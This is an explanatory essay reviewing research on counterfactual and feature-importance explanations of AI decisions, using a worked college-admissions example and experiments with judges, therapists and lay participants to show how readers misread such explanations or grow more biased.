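# How decision-makers and supervisors read counterfactual explanations differently, and how explanations can strengthen cognitive biases

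## What a counterfactual explanation says and who reads it

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the facts of a case that would have led an AI model to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave what has become the standard example, in which a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation does not describe the inside of the model, which may hold millions of numbers that no applicant could follow.

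Wachter and her co-authors had that applicant in mind. They wanted people subject to automated decisions to understand a decision, contest it if they had grounds, and know what to change before trying again. But in many institutions the applicant is not the only reader. The model produces a score, which a decision-maker, such as a loan officer, judge or recruiter, considers when deciding the case. A supervisor usually reviews, approves or answers for these decisions. Both the decision-maker and the supervisor may see the same explanation, but neither can act on it as the applicant can, by earning more money.

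*Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) describes a university admissions officer who works from test results, school grades and a suitability score that the college's own model computes. In one scenario, two officers decide differently on the same applicant because they infer different probabilities from the same profile. The paper calls such a difference causal perception when it comes from different beliefs about causes. The case below uses this setting and adds a supervisor and some arithmetic.

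### One rejection, two correct explanations

This example is invented. A college scores each applicant on the SAT, a US entrance test marked out of 1600, and on grade point average (GPA), which runs up to 4:

score = 0.6 × (SAT / 1600) + 0.4 × (GPA / 4)

The college admits anyone who scores 0.80 or more. An applicant with an SAT of 1200 and a GPA of 3.4 gets 0.45 + 0.34 = 0.79, so the college rejects her. It would have admitted her with an SAT of 1230 (a score of 0.801) or a GPA of 3.5 (a score of exactly 0.80). Her rejection therefore has two correct counterfactual explanations, and the officer could see only the SAT explanation while the supervisor sees only the GPA explanation.

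Software that produces such statements has to search for them. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, a study of judges, write the search compactly:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the actual case (1200 and 3.4), f is the model together with its cut-off, y′ is the desired output (admission), and d measures the distance between two cases. The search picks the imaginary applicant most like the real one from all those the rule would admit. Wachter and colleagues' original formula replaces the strict condition with a penalty and minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Runs from different random starting points can give different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people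 several.

A counterfactual is easier to read if it is proximate, meaning its values are close to the real ones, and sparse, meaning it changes few features. Making it more proximate can make it less sparse. For example, the applicant would also have got in with an SAT of 1210 and a GPA of 3.47 (0.801). Each number changes less than it would have to alone, but the reader has to keep two changes in mind.

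Which explanation the program prints depends heavily on d, because someone has to decide how many SAT points are worth a tenth of a grade point. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median, and add up the results. Suppose the deviation among the college's applicants is 100 points for the SAT and 0.3 for GPA. The SAT change then comes to 30/100 = 0.30 and the GPA change to 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, so the program prints the SAT explanation. If the GPA deviation were 0.4, the GPA change would come to only 0.25, and the program would print the GPA explanation for the same applicant under the same scoring rule.

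The effect also appears in real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier GPA and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. They asked what would bring each student's prediction to the average. For a student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT of 48, a distance that ignored the different scales of the features gave a GPA of −1.6, which no student can have. With the scaled distance, the GPA stayed at 3.7 and the LSAT fell to 32.4.

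The same exercise shows how supervisors looking for discrimination could miss it. In the published results, the final counterfactuals changed both race and the test score for the Black students but left race unchanged for the white students. Someone who read only the white students' explanations would have found no sign that race mattered to the network, although it did. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute shows that the output depends on it, but one that leaves the attribute unchanged does not show that the attribute was irrelevant.

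*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines an explanation as a set of features that meets two conditions, neither of which involves distance: resetting all the features to chosen reference values, such as the population average, changes the decision, and resetting only some of them does not. The second condition excludes unnecessary features. "With an SAT of 1230 and a GPA of 3.5 she would have got in" is true, but it is not an explanation under this definition because either change alone would have been enough.

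### The same case by feature importance

Feature importance is the main alternative to counterfactual explanations, and a good deal of the experimental evidence on biased reading concerns it. A feature importance explanation scores how much each input contributed to the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of the case one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, a feature's score is simply its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

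With invented averages of 1300 for the SAT and 3.5 for GPA, the average applicant scores 0.8375. The rejected applicant scores 0.0475 lower, and this gap divides up as follows.

| | SAT | GPA |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value | 1200 | 3.4 |
| Value that would have sufficed alone | 1230 | 3.5 |
| Contribution to the score (feature importance) | −0.0375 | −0.0100 |

On the bottom row, the SAT looks nearly four times as important as the GPA. The row above shows that either another tenth of a grade point or thirty more SAT points would have got the applicant in. Both rows are right, because the bottom one shows how much each feature contributed to the result and the one above shows which changes would have reversed it. The contributions also depend on the comparison pool. If the average SAT were 1150, this applicant's 1200 would count in her favour (+0.019), but thirty more points would still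 have got her in.

In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) distinguish counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from feature importance, which explains a predicted score. In their hiring example, adding the programming language Python to a CV would have earned the candidate an interview, yet Python ranks below other features in the candidate's SHAP chart. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors show that the two kinds of explanation still differ when the feature weights are computed for the decision instead of the score. They compare two rules that each give a positive decision to a case with features A and B. Under the first rule, either feature is enough, so only removing both would reverse the decision. Under the second, the case needs both, so removing either would reverse it. SHAP gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each under both rules.

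Feature importance shows how the whole score came about, an advantage over the two lines about 1230 and 3.5. But because the formats differ, a finding about how people read one is at most weak evidence of how they read the other.

### Three readings of one sentence

The full GPA explanation is that the model's score would have been high enough for admission if her GPA had been 3.5. A reader can interpret this in at least three ways.

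Strictly, a counterfactual explanation is a claim about the model. With a GPA of 3.5 and the SAT score still at 1200, the formula gives a different output. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it with those values, which is why Fernández-Loría and colleagues regard the causes of a computer's decision as easier to establish than causes in nature. They add that the result need not reveal anything about causes outside the computer.

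Many readers will instead hear a claim about the world: better grades make for successful students, so this applicant would have done better at college with a 3.5. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence. Most predictive models pick up associations, and the outcome a model predicts can be the cause of the feature it uses. In an example from Tešić and Hahn (2022), *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, a model might predict a higher salary for Tom if he rented a penthouse, since people with penthouses tend to earn more, but renting one is unlikely to raise his salary. Wachter and colleagues give a starker example in a footnote, where a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. It can be true that the person would not have trusted them without that star sign, but this is evidence only of what the person believes about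 Capricorns.

Readers are tempted to treat a counterfactual explanation in admissions as a claim about the world, partly because admission is itself an event in the world. If the college follows the score and keeps the same rule next year, "raise your GPA to 3.5 and you will get in" is sound advice. But the formula doesn't support the claim that a student who raises her GPA will thrive at the college. The explanation also assumes that everything else stays fixed. A student who studied hard enough to raise her grades would quite likely raise her test score too, so there may be very few applicants who reach a 3.5 while their test score stays at 1200.

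The last way to read the sentence is as a fact about this applicant. The reader may think that her file has changed and her GPA is now 3.5. The judges whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed at first made this kind of mistake, taking hypothetical changes to a defendant's record for real ones. A milder mistake, and an easier one to make, is to assume that grades are her weak point because the explanation mentions them. Her GPA is a tenth of a point below the average given above, while her SAT score is a hundred points below. If the program printed the GPA explanation, it did so because of the distance measure, and a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that she has poor grades.

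### Biases, and how to tell whether an explanation adds to them

A misreading of this kind need not be a bias. It may be a plain misunderstanding that one sentence of instruction clears up. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from what the evidence warrants, so it pushes in a predictable direction across many cases. (Whether the model itself treats some group unfairly is a separate matter.)

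Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or weighting evidence so that it supports what one already believes. An officer who is convinced that tests measure talent may welcome the SAT explanation as proof and dismiss the GPA explanation as a quirk of the software, though the two have the same standing. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. An officer who sees the model's output of 0.79 may ignore a remarkable recommendation letter that the model never received.

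Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong. The term describes behavior, and automation bias is one possible cause. For example, an officer who is short of time may follow a wrong score without overestimating the model. To measure overreliance, researchers need cases in which they know the model is wrong. If they observe only that people agree with the model more often, they cannot tell whether those people have become more gullible or better informed.

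Bias amplification means that a bias is larger when people see a model's output with an explanation than when they see the same output without one. To test for it, a researcher needs to show one group the case and the model's output, show another group the same case and output plus the explanation, and compare the size of the bias in the two groups. A third group that works without any model is a useful addition, but it cannot replace the group that sees the output alone, because the output by itself may already have changed people's minds.

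In an experiment, Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise Tom, who wants a higher salary, about nine factors ranging from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group was told nothing about an AI system. A second learned that a system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom, and a third also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor. When asked how well the factors go with high pay, the people who received explanations answered differently from the no-AI group (p = .002). So did the people who saw only the prediction (p = .03), and the two AI groups did not detectably differ from each other (p = .36). Without the prediction-only group, the difference would have been attributed to the explanations.

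Explanations did affect answers to another question, whether Tom should take up each factor in the hope of earning more. People who had seen only the prediction answered much like those who had heard of no AI (p = .74), while those who had seen explanations gave higher ratings than the prediction-only group (p < .001). A claim that explanations amplify a bias needs this second comparison. With about thirty people in each group, the failures to detect a difference are weaker evidence than the difference the experiment did find. Still, a second, larger experiment again found no detectable difference between the two AI groups on the first question (p = .31).

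A study can also use each person as their own comparison. Yacoby and colleagues showed judges a risk model's recommendation, asked for a decision, then showed them the counterfactual explanation and asked whether they wanted to revise. This keeps the output constant, but people may stick to an answer they have just defended aloud, or change it because they were asked twice. A separate group that gets a second look without an explanation would reveal both effects. In a study of supervisors, both groups have to see the decision-maker's verdict and the model's output, but only one group should see the explanation. Otherwise the study cannot separate deference to a colleague from the effect of the explanation.

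## The case that counterfactual explanations help people judge a model

Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone could convey the workings of a large neural network to a layperson, who can keep only about seven items in mind at once. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem because it describes only how the output depends on the facts of the case. The reader doesn't need to see the model's internals, so the company that owns the model can keep them secret.

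The argument also draws on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller surveyed research on this from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A shorter paper that draws on the survey, *Explainable AI* (2017), highlights the finding that why-questions are contrastive. They take the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person asking had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that such a question is often easier to answer than a bare "why", because the answer requires only the difference between the two cases, not the causes they share. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) applies this to counterfactual explanations, which identify the input changes that would have produced the other outcome. For the rejected college applicant, "thirty more SAT points" is a complete answer to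 why the college didn't admit her.

But this answer is complete only for a reader who has the same foil in mind as the software. A supervisor who wonders why the college rejected this applicant and accepted her classmate has a different foil in mind, so knowing about the thirty points may not help the supervisor.

*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) draws on the psychologist Ruth Byrne's research into how people form counterfactuals. It describes a person as holding two scenarios in mind, the real one and an imagined alternative. People usually change only a few things in the alternative, preferably recent events that someone could have controlled. After a failure, the counterfactual can serve as a plan. For example, a student who thinks "I would have passed if I had revised" knows to revise next time. Proponents hope that people will use computed counterfactuals in the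 same way. This needs testing, because people choose their own counterfactuals based on what they know and believe, while a program chooses by a distance measure.

Counterfactual explanations can also help people contest decisions. Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as giving people a binding right to contest certain fully automated decisions but no binding right to an explanation. The law also lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but the company doesn't have to tell them which data affected the decision, so someone with a long record might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual explanation identifies data that affected the decision, so they can check those items first.

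An admissions officer or a supervisor could use it the same way. Suppose the GPA explanation leads the officer to check the applicant's transcript and find that someone typed 3.4 instead of 3.6. The correct score is 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.81, so she is admitted.

A counterfactual explanation holds everything else fixed. This does no harm when a person is checking her file for errors, because correcting a mistyped GPA doesn't change her SAT score. Wachter and colleagues give the search for such errors as one reason for doing without a causal model. They also allow that counterfactuals built on an accurate causal model might eventually help experts, such as doctors deciding how to move a patient out of a risk group. Wachter and colleagues' case is strongest for a person checking her own file. Whether counterfactuals help professionals judge a model better has to be tested in experiments.

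### Finding an explanation helpful and predicting the app

Readers may like an explanation even if it doesn't help them predict what the model will do next, and being able to predict this may not improve their decisions. Four online experiments with 720 participants in total show how much these outcomes can differ.

Participants first saw 16 cases from an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Each case showed the inputs, such as body weight and units of alcohol, the app's output, and a one-line explanation. Some participants read counterfactual explanations (a woman under the limit would have been over it if she had drunk more), while others read the same content as causal statements (she was under the limit because she had drunk little). Other groups saw the same cases with technical labels, presented as coming from a chemical safety app, so everyday knowledge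 of alcohol didn't help them. Everyone then received 16 new cases without the app's output.

Participants in the first experiment rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements (p < .001), but when they had to predict the app's output, they were no more accurate after reading counterfactuals than after reading causal statements (p = .71). Neither group learned much. Average accuracy was 66% for the alcohol app and 56% for the chemical app, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment had no group without explanations, so the explanations may not have contributed even to these modest results.

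The second experiment asked participants to imagine that each new case was their own and to say whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. The counterfactual readers matched the app, which was always right, slightly more often than the others (p ≈ .03). This is the best result for counterfactuals in the series, but it looks weaker when split by outcome. The counterfactual readers were about 15 percentage points more accurate than the others on the safe cases, but about 8 points less accurate on the dangerous ones (the midpoints of the published confidence intervals). Since the only answers were yes and no, they said yes more often in both kinds of case. They may have become more willing to drive without becoming much better at telling when it was safe. The researchers prefer another account, that explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome, as a counterfactual does for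 a safe case and a causal statement does for a dangerous one.

In the last two experiments the app was always wrong, and its explanations were wrong in the same way, for example that drinking less would put a person over the limit. People no longer preferred counterfactuals, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference to their predictions or their own decisions. Agreement with the alcohol app fell to 42% and 43%, below the rate of guessing, because people relied on what they already knew about alcohol. They had no such knowledge to use with the chemical app, and agreement stayed near 50%. Knowing the subject protected people from the app's errors, and counterfactuals gave no detectable extra protection, though an app that is always wrong is an extreme case.

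### Showing a better result or a worse one

An upward counterfactual describes a better result than the real one, and a downward counterfactual describes a worse one. Wachter and colleagues' loan example is upward. The example of the drinker who would have been over the limit on an empty stomach is downward. Kuhl and colleagues cite the second app experiment as a hint that downward counterfactuals might guide people's own choices better. They tested this idea in a computer game. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) had introduced the game and used it to compare giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation.

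Players feed a pack of 20 aliens over 12 rounds and try to make the pack grow. In each round, they choose up to six leaves of each of five plants. A model sets the growth by a hidden rule. More leaves of plant 2 help, up to five, but only if the meal has one or two leaves of plant 4. After every second round, one group saw a slightly different meal that would have done better, another saw one that would have done worse, a mixed group saw one of each, and a control group saw only its past choices. The researchers analysed the games of 158 of the 161 participants.

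Upward counterfactuals helped most. Players who received them outperformed the control group from round 4, the downward group from round 7 and the mixed group from round 8. The mixed group beat the control group over the last five rounds. Downward counterfactuals gave no detectable advantage over no explanation. Kuhl and colleagues explain the pattern by regulatory fit, meaning that upward counterfactuals matched the players' goal of improving. The same idea could reconcile these results with those of the app experiments, where people deciding whether to drive had more reason to care about what would put them over the limit.

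Players could do well in the game without understanding the model, by copying the suggested meal or going further in the same direction. When asked afterwards which plants mattered, the upward group got 6.6 of 10 answers right on average, compared with 5.2 in the downward group (p = .028) and 6.7 in the control group. The control figure is probably too high, because the analysis dropped people who answered "I do not know" and many in that group did. Still, there is no evidence here that upward counterfactuals taught players more about the model than its results alone did. The groups' ratings of how clear and usable the feedback was did not differ detectably (p = .147), although their performance differed a great deal.

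The game also removes the difficulty that decision-makers face, which is judging whether to believe the model's output at all. In the game, the model determines how many aliens there are, so a claim about the model is also a claim about the world, and the model can never be wrong. A loan officer or judge has no such guarantee. It also isn't obvious which outcome is "better" for decision-makers, since an admission is good news for the applicant but may be a mistake for the college.

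### Rejecting wrong outputs in stroke rehabilitation

The most encouraging evidence on wrong outputs comes from Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. They recruited seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years of experience, and ten students with no background in stroke care. The participants watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and judged how fully each person completed the movement and whether the trunk or shoulder was compensating for a weak arm.

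Each participant made eight decisions in each of two conditions, which came in random order. For each decision, they gave a first assessment from the video alone, then saw the model's score with an explanation and gave a final assessment. In one condition, the explanation was a feature-importance chart that compared the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three measurements with the highest SHAP scores. In the other, participants saw the same chart plus written counterfactuals, for instance that lower values for two shoulder and elbow measurements would have changed the score from full to limited range of motion. The study therefore tests what counterfactuals add to feature importance. Because no condition showed the score without an explanation, the study can't measure the effect of either explanation compared with none.

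Lee and Chew expected feature importance to help people confirm the model's score, and counterfactuals to make them stop and think about what would change it. They chose cases so that the model was wrong in five of every eight, to see whether people would catch its errors.

With counterfactuals, participants made 29 more correct decisions out of 136 (p < .01). The gain was 24 of 80 among the students and only 5 of 56 among the therapists (p < .1). The abstract reports a 21% reduction in overreliance, but 21% is these 29 decisions as a share of all 136, including those where the model was right. The published breakdown shows two effects pulling against each other:

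| Model's output | Decisions per condition | Change when counterfactuals were added |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 85 | 39 more rejections, all correct |
| Right | 51 | 10 more rejections, all mistaken |

Rejections rose by 46 percentage points when the model was wrong and by 20 points when it was right, so participants became both more discerning and more sceptical overall. More scepticism helps when the model is wrong most of the time. But if the same two shifts occurred with a model that had a 10% error rate, people would catch about 5 more errors and reject about 18 more correct scores in every 100 cases. The two numbers would be equal at an error rate of about 30%. This is only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a better model, but the model in the study was much better than the chosen cases suggest. In its development tests, its F1 scores, a standard measure of accuracy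 with a maximum of 1, were 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation.

Even with counterfactuals, the therapists and the students did worse after seeing the model's wrong scores than in their own first assessments. The therapists' F1 (here out of 100) fell by 8.6 points when wrong scores came with feature importance alone, and by 2.8 points when counterfactuals were added. The students' F1 fell by 18 and 14 points, respectively.

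Participants found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and took 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. The benefit may therefore have come from slowing down rather than from the content of the counterfactuals, and any additional text might have had a similar effect. Average trust was 45 out of 100, compared with about 74 for feature importance alone. Lee and Chew read the lower figure as better calibrated because the model was right in only 37.5% of the cases, though a general loss of confidence would also have lowered trust. Other work does not show a consistent effect on trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes conflicting earlier findings. In its own experiment, ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly change how much people relied on the model, but a version that gave ranges of values did.

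### Predicting reoffending with an explained score

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) reports a larger experiment, whose main strength is that it includes a group the stroke study lacks, one that saw the model's score without an explanation. In the experiment, 559 online workers each judged 30 real defendants from the United States, rating from 0 to 10 how likely each person was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and a second also saw a model's risk score. Two more groups saw the score with three counterfactuals. In the "diverse" version, the counterfactuals could change any of the model's six inputs, while in the "selective" version they could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge. The last two groups saw the score with feature importance,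 either the full list or just the strongest factor in each direction.

The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (f − o)², where f is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. A prediction of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the person reoffends and 0.51 otherwise. The model averaged 0.80, and the published figures imply about 0.71 for people working without it. A group's gain is the share of this gap that it closed:

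| What participants saw with the profile | Gain |
|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.56 |
| Score and full feature importance | 0.54 |
| Score and selective feature importance | 0.47 |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.45 |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.38 |

Every group given an explanation did better than the people who had no model (p < .005), but none did significantly better than the group shown only the model's score. Both counterfactual groups did numerically worse than that score-only group.

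The diverse counterfactuals did better on two narrower measures. People in that group were the only ones whose opinion of the model's accuracy tracked the accuracy they had seen (p < .05). They were also the only ones who predicted significantly better than people given just the score when the model had wrongly flagged or cleared a defendant (p < .05). This second result agrees with the stroke study, and so does the lack of an overall gain. That lack would make sense if the same people also departed from the model more often when it was right. But both results meet only the conventional threshold for significance, and the study ran more than two dozen tests, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

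Participants saw each defendant's race, although the model did not use it. In every group shown a score, they adjusted it downwards more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was smallest with the score alone (0.15) and largest with diverse counterfactuals (0.59), though Ibrahim and colleagues do not report a test comparing the groups. Some participants distrusted such algorithms from the start, and one described lowering African-American defendants' scores in the belief that the software would reflect society's racism. People can therefore depart from a model's score because of prior beliefs about the model as well as a careful reading of the explanation. No explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in participants' own false alarms.

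Proponents could fairly object that these were poor counterfactuals. The program generated them at random for variety, and participants complained of absurdly long criminal records, unrelated crimes and large jumps in age. Wachter and colleagues had in mind the smallest change, and these were much larger. One participant had a more fundamental complaint, and ignored the explanations because they showed how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it had decided as it did. According to the contrastive theory, showing how the decision could have been different should also have explained why it was made.

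### Which outcome each study supports

The four sets of experiments compared counterfactuals with different things, and their results differ by outcome.

| | Compared with | Satisfaction | Grasp of the model | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App experiments | Causal statements | Higher when the app was right | No better at predicting it | Slightly better when the app was right |
| Kuhl and colleagues | No explanation | No detectable difference | No detectable gain | Better with upward counterfactuals |
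| Lee and Chew | Feature importance alone | Lower | Trust nearer the model's low accuracy | Better with a mostly wrong model |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Score alone | Not measured for the bare score | Better sense of accuracy with the diverse version | No overall gain, some on the model's errors |

The claim that counterfactuals help people predict a model has the least support, although it is the closest to what proponents mean by understanding. There is evidence that counterfactuals improve decisions, but only from a game in which the model cannot be wrong and a clinical task in which it was usually wrong. People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring either outcome. An institution that let its staff pick the explanation they liked best would have adopted counterfactuals for the app, where they did not improve prediction, and dropped them for the stroke assessments,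 where people using them caught 39 more errors.

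## Evidence that readers mistake what the explanation claims

People who predict a model's decisions no better after reading its counterfactual explanations may have misread them. In the college example, a reader might mistake the hypothetical for fact and think the applicant now has a GPA of 3.5. A reader might also mistake a claim about the model for a claim about the world, and think better grades would have made her a stronger student. Or a reader might generalize from her case, and conclude that the college wants a 3.5 from every applicant or that grades affect the model's decisions most.

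Researchers have observed all three mistakes. Experienced judges mistook the hypothetical for fact, while the evidence for the other two mistakes comes from laypeople.

### Taking the hypothetical for fact

Yacoby and colleagues studied eight US state court judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, all in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool from Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy. The PSA has nine inputs: the defendant's age, any charge already pending, and seven measures of past dealings with the criminal justice system. It assigns points to each input and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant, if released, will be arrested on a new charge and one for the risk of missing a court hearing. A separate flag marks a high risk of arrest for violence. Each district uses its own grid to turn the scores into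 a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject. In the study, the recommendations ran from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

With only nine inputs, a program can try every combination. The researchers' program kept the combinations that were possible, differed from the defendant's real record in a single factor, and led to another recommendation. For one example defendant, the tool recommended D, release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. The program found four changes that would have altered this:

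| Factor | Real record | Hypothetical record | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearings in the past two years | Two or more | One | D to B (a phone call every month) |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | Yes | No | D to C (a meeting every month) |
| Age at arrest | 23 or older | 21 or 22 | D to E (electronic monitoring or home detention) |
| Another charge pending | No | Yes | D to F (no release) |

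On the judge's screen, a box on the left showed changes that made the recommendation less restrictive, and a box on the right showed those that made it more restrictive.

The judges had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, with an average of 16.4. Each spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while considering defendants the researchers had created from real Iowa cases. They got through 4.4 cases on average. In each case they made a decision, saw the counterfactuals, and could then revise their decision.

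The judges could read the display before the cases began. They had read a tutorial and answered three comprehension questions, such as whether the tool would have recommended B if the defendant had never been sentenced to incarceration. All of them eventually answered correctly, though half needed a second try at the incarceration question because they had looked at the wrong line.

Even so, all eight judges then believed the changes were real. One saw a counterfactual with a single missed hearing and asked whether that was now the man's record. The same judge asked what a pending charge was, although the charge existed only in the explanation. Another, looking at the two boxes, asked about the defendant, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" The question makes sense if the judge believed the record had changed, because the same man can't have become both a better and a worse risk.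 Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who detained someone over a hypothetical conviction would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

When a judge seemed to be making this mistake, the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical and showed how the tool behaved. The judges then stopped considering the explanations. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked, and the paper takes its title from this question. Another judge kept the same decision and felt even more certain of it.

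The researchers had hoped that judges would use the counterfactuals to see how easily the recommendation changes. In the example above, missing one fewer hearing would change the recommendation from fortnightly meetings to a monthly phone call. A judge could reasonably doubt that a single hearing should matter so much, and give the recommendation less weight. None of the judges did this in the cases they decided.

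Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Law students learn to ask, in a negligence case, whether the plaintiff would still have been harmed if the defendant had acted more carefully. That question imagines someone in the case acting differently, whereas the PSA counterfactuals changed a record that the defendant could no longer change, in order to show something about the tool. On this account, the judges expected the kind of counterfactual they knew, so they first took the changes as real and then dismissed them on learning that they were hypothetical.

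One of the paper's examples fits this account poorly. In some employment discrimination cases, the court must ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the plaintiff had been another race. Race isn't something the plaintiff did, and the question tests how the manager decides, much as a PSA counterfactual tests how the tool works. So judges already know at least one legal question that could help them read these explanations correctly.

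The judges may also have ignored the explanations simply because they gave the tool's recommendations little weight, and so had little reason to study how easily those recommendations would change. Several said that they looked mainly at the charge and the record, and one said that they never looked at the tool's output when deciding cases in court. The study can't separate this possibility from the effect of legal training, because it has no comparison group of non-judges.

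The study was small, used one display and involved no real defendants. Judges may also play down a tool that they see as a threat to their expertise, and people in general are poor at describing how they reach decisions. These problems cast more doubt on the reasons the judges gave than on the misreading itself, which showed in the questions they asked as they worked. But the study can't show how common the misreading is. The eight judges weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, eight out of eight would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 63%.

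### Taking the model for the world

In Tešić and Hahn's experiments, participants advised Tom on how to raise his salary. Those who had read counterfactual explanations of an AI system's prediction recommended the nine factors in the explanations more strongly than those who had seen only the prediction. One explanation was that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted that he earned at least £30,000. The other eight had the same form, so they all described what would change the system's prediction, not what would raise Tom's salary.

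Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each factor, and Tešić and Hahn treat this rating as a measure of causal belief.

The researchers chose some factors that plausibly cause high pay, such as an advanced degree, some that seem irrelevant to it, such as the plant, and some that are more likely to result from it, such as renting a penthouse. For the degree and for working in a particular sector, the three groups' recommendations did not differ detectably (p = .12). People recommended these strongly anyway, so the ratings had little room to rise. For the other seven factors, the groups differed clearly (p < .001). The explanations therefore had the most influence where people had the least reason to believe in a cause. The influence was modest (η² = .03), since the groups accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings, and few participants would have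 recommended that Tom rent a penthouse.

People who saw the explanations also learned that each factor pushed the prediction upwards, which the prediction-only group wasn't told. This did not detectably raise their ratings of how well the factors go with high pay, which is evidence against the possibility that they recommended the factors because they thought them better predictors of pay. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals themselves changed people's causal beliefs. They did not test another type of explanation with the same information, so we can't tell from their results whether a feature importance chart would have had the same effect. They also used an invented and rather strange AI system, in which an office plant was enough to change the prediction.

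Their second experiment tested a correction on 271 people. It used the same three groups (no AI, prediction only, and prediction with explanations) and gave half of each group a warning note. The note for those with explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with high pay may not cause it, and that the explanations also describe these correlations. Participants read the note on a separate page at the start and saw a reminder before they answered the questions.

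People who saw explanations with the note recommended the factors less strongly than people who saw explanations without it (p = .01). The ratings of those who saw the note were not detectably different from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = .63), so the note appears to have cancelled the increase that the explanations had produced.

The note did not bring people back to the answers they would have given without any AI. According to Tešić and Hahn's full list of comparisons, people who had read both the explanations and the note still recommended the factors more strongly than people who had read a similar note but had not heard about an AI system (p = .002). The note also had no detectable effect on people who had seen only the prediction (p = .39). Apparently, hearing that an AI system used a factor was enough to make people recommend that factor more strongly, and a warning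 about correlation didn't undo this. It is less certain that hearing about the system was enough, because the prediction alone had made no detectable difference to recommendations in the first experiment.

The note also nearly told people the right answer just before they answered. Some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The experiment took less than ten minutes on average, so it can't show whether an employee who read such a note during training would remember it months later.

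People's existing beliefs about pay also shaped their answers. Two readers with different beliefs about causes can interpret the same sentence differently even when neither misreads it, which Alvarez and Ruggieri call causal perception.

### Taking one case for a general rule

A counterfactual explanation gives the model's output for two sets of facts, the real one and an altered one. Readers usually want to know more, such as which factor mattered most or whether the same change would work for somebody else, and many believe that the explanation contains this information.

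In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read about models that rated people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. One counterfactual explanation was that a person would have been rated low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. Each participant also saw three other types of explanation: a feature importance chart for the whole model, a plot of how the output varied with two features, and the model's own equation or decision tree.

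For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but gave no information about the other, so the correct answer for that one was always "cannot infer". For counterfactual explanations, the statement that couldn't be inferred was about how important the two features were.

Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. With counterfactuals, 53% of participants correctly judged the statement that the explanation settled, and 39% recognised that they couldn't infer whether the features were the important ones. The other 61% thought they could infer this from the explanation, although a program that searches for the nearest change need not pick the most important factor.

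With the other types of explanation, more people understood what could be concluded (68% for the feature importance chart and 85% for the plot), but significantly fewer than 39% recognised what could not. A common mistake with the chart was to conclude that a feature had raised or lowered a particular person's risk, when the chart showed only how much the model relied on that feature overall. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more likely to mislead. This may be right, but each type of explanation was tested with different statements, and some may have been harder than others. The comparison within the counterfactuals doesn't depend on this conclusion.

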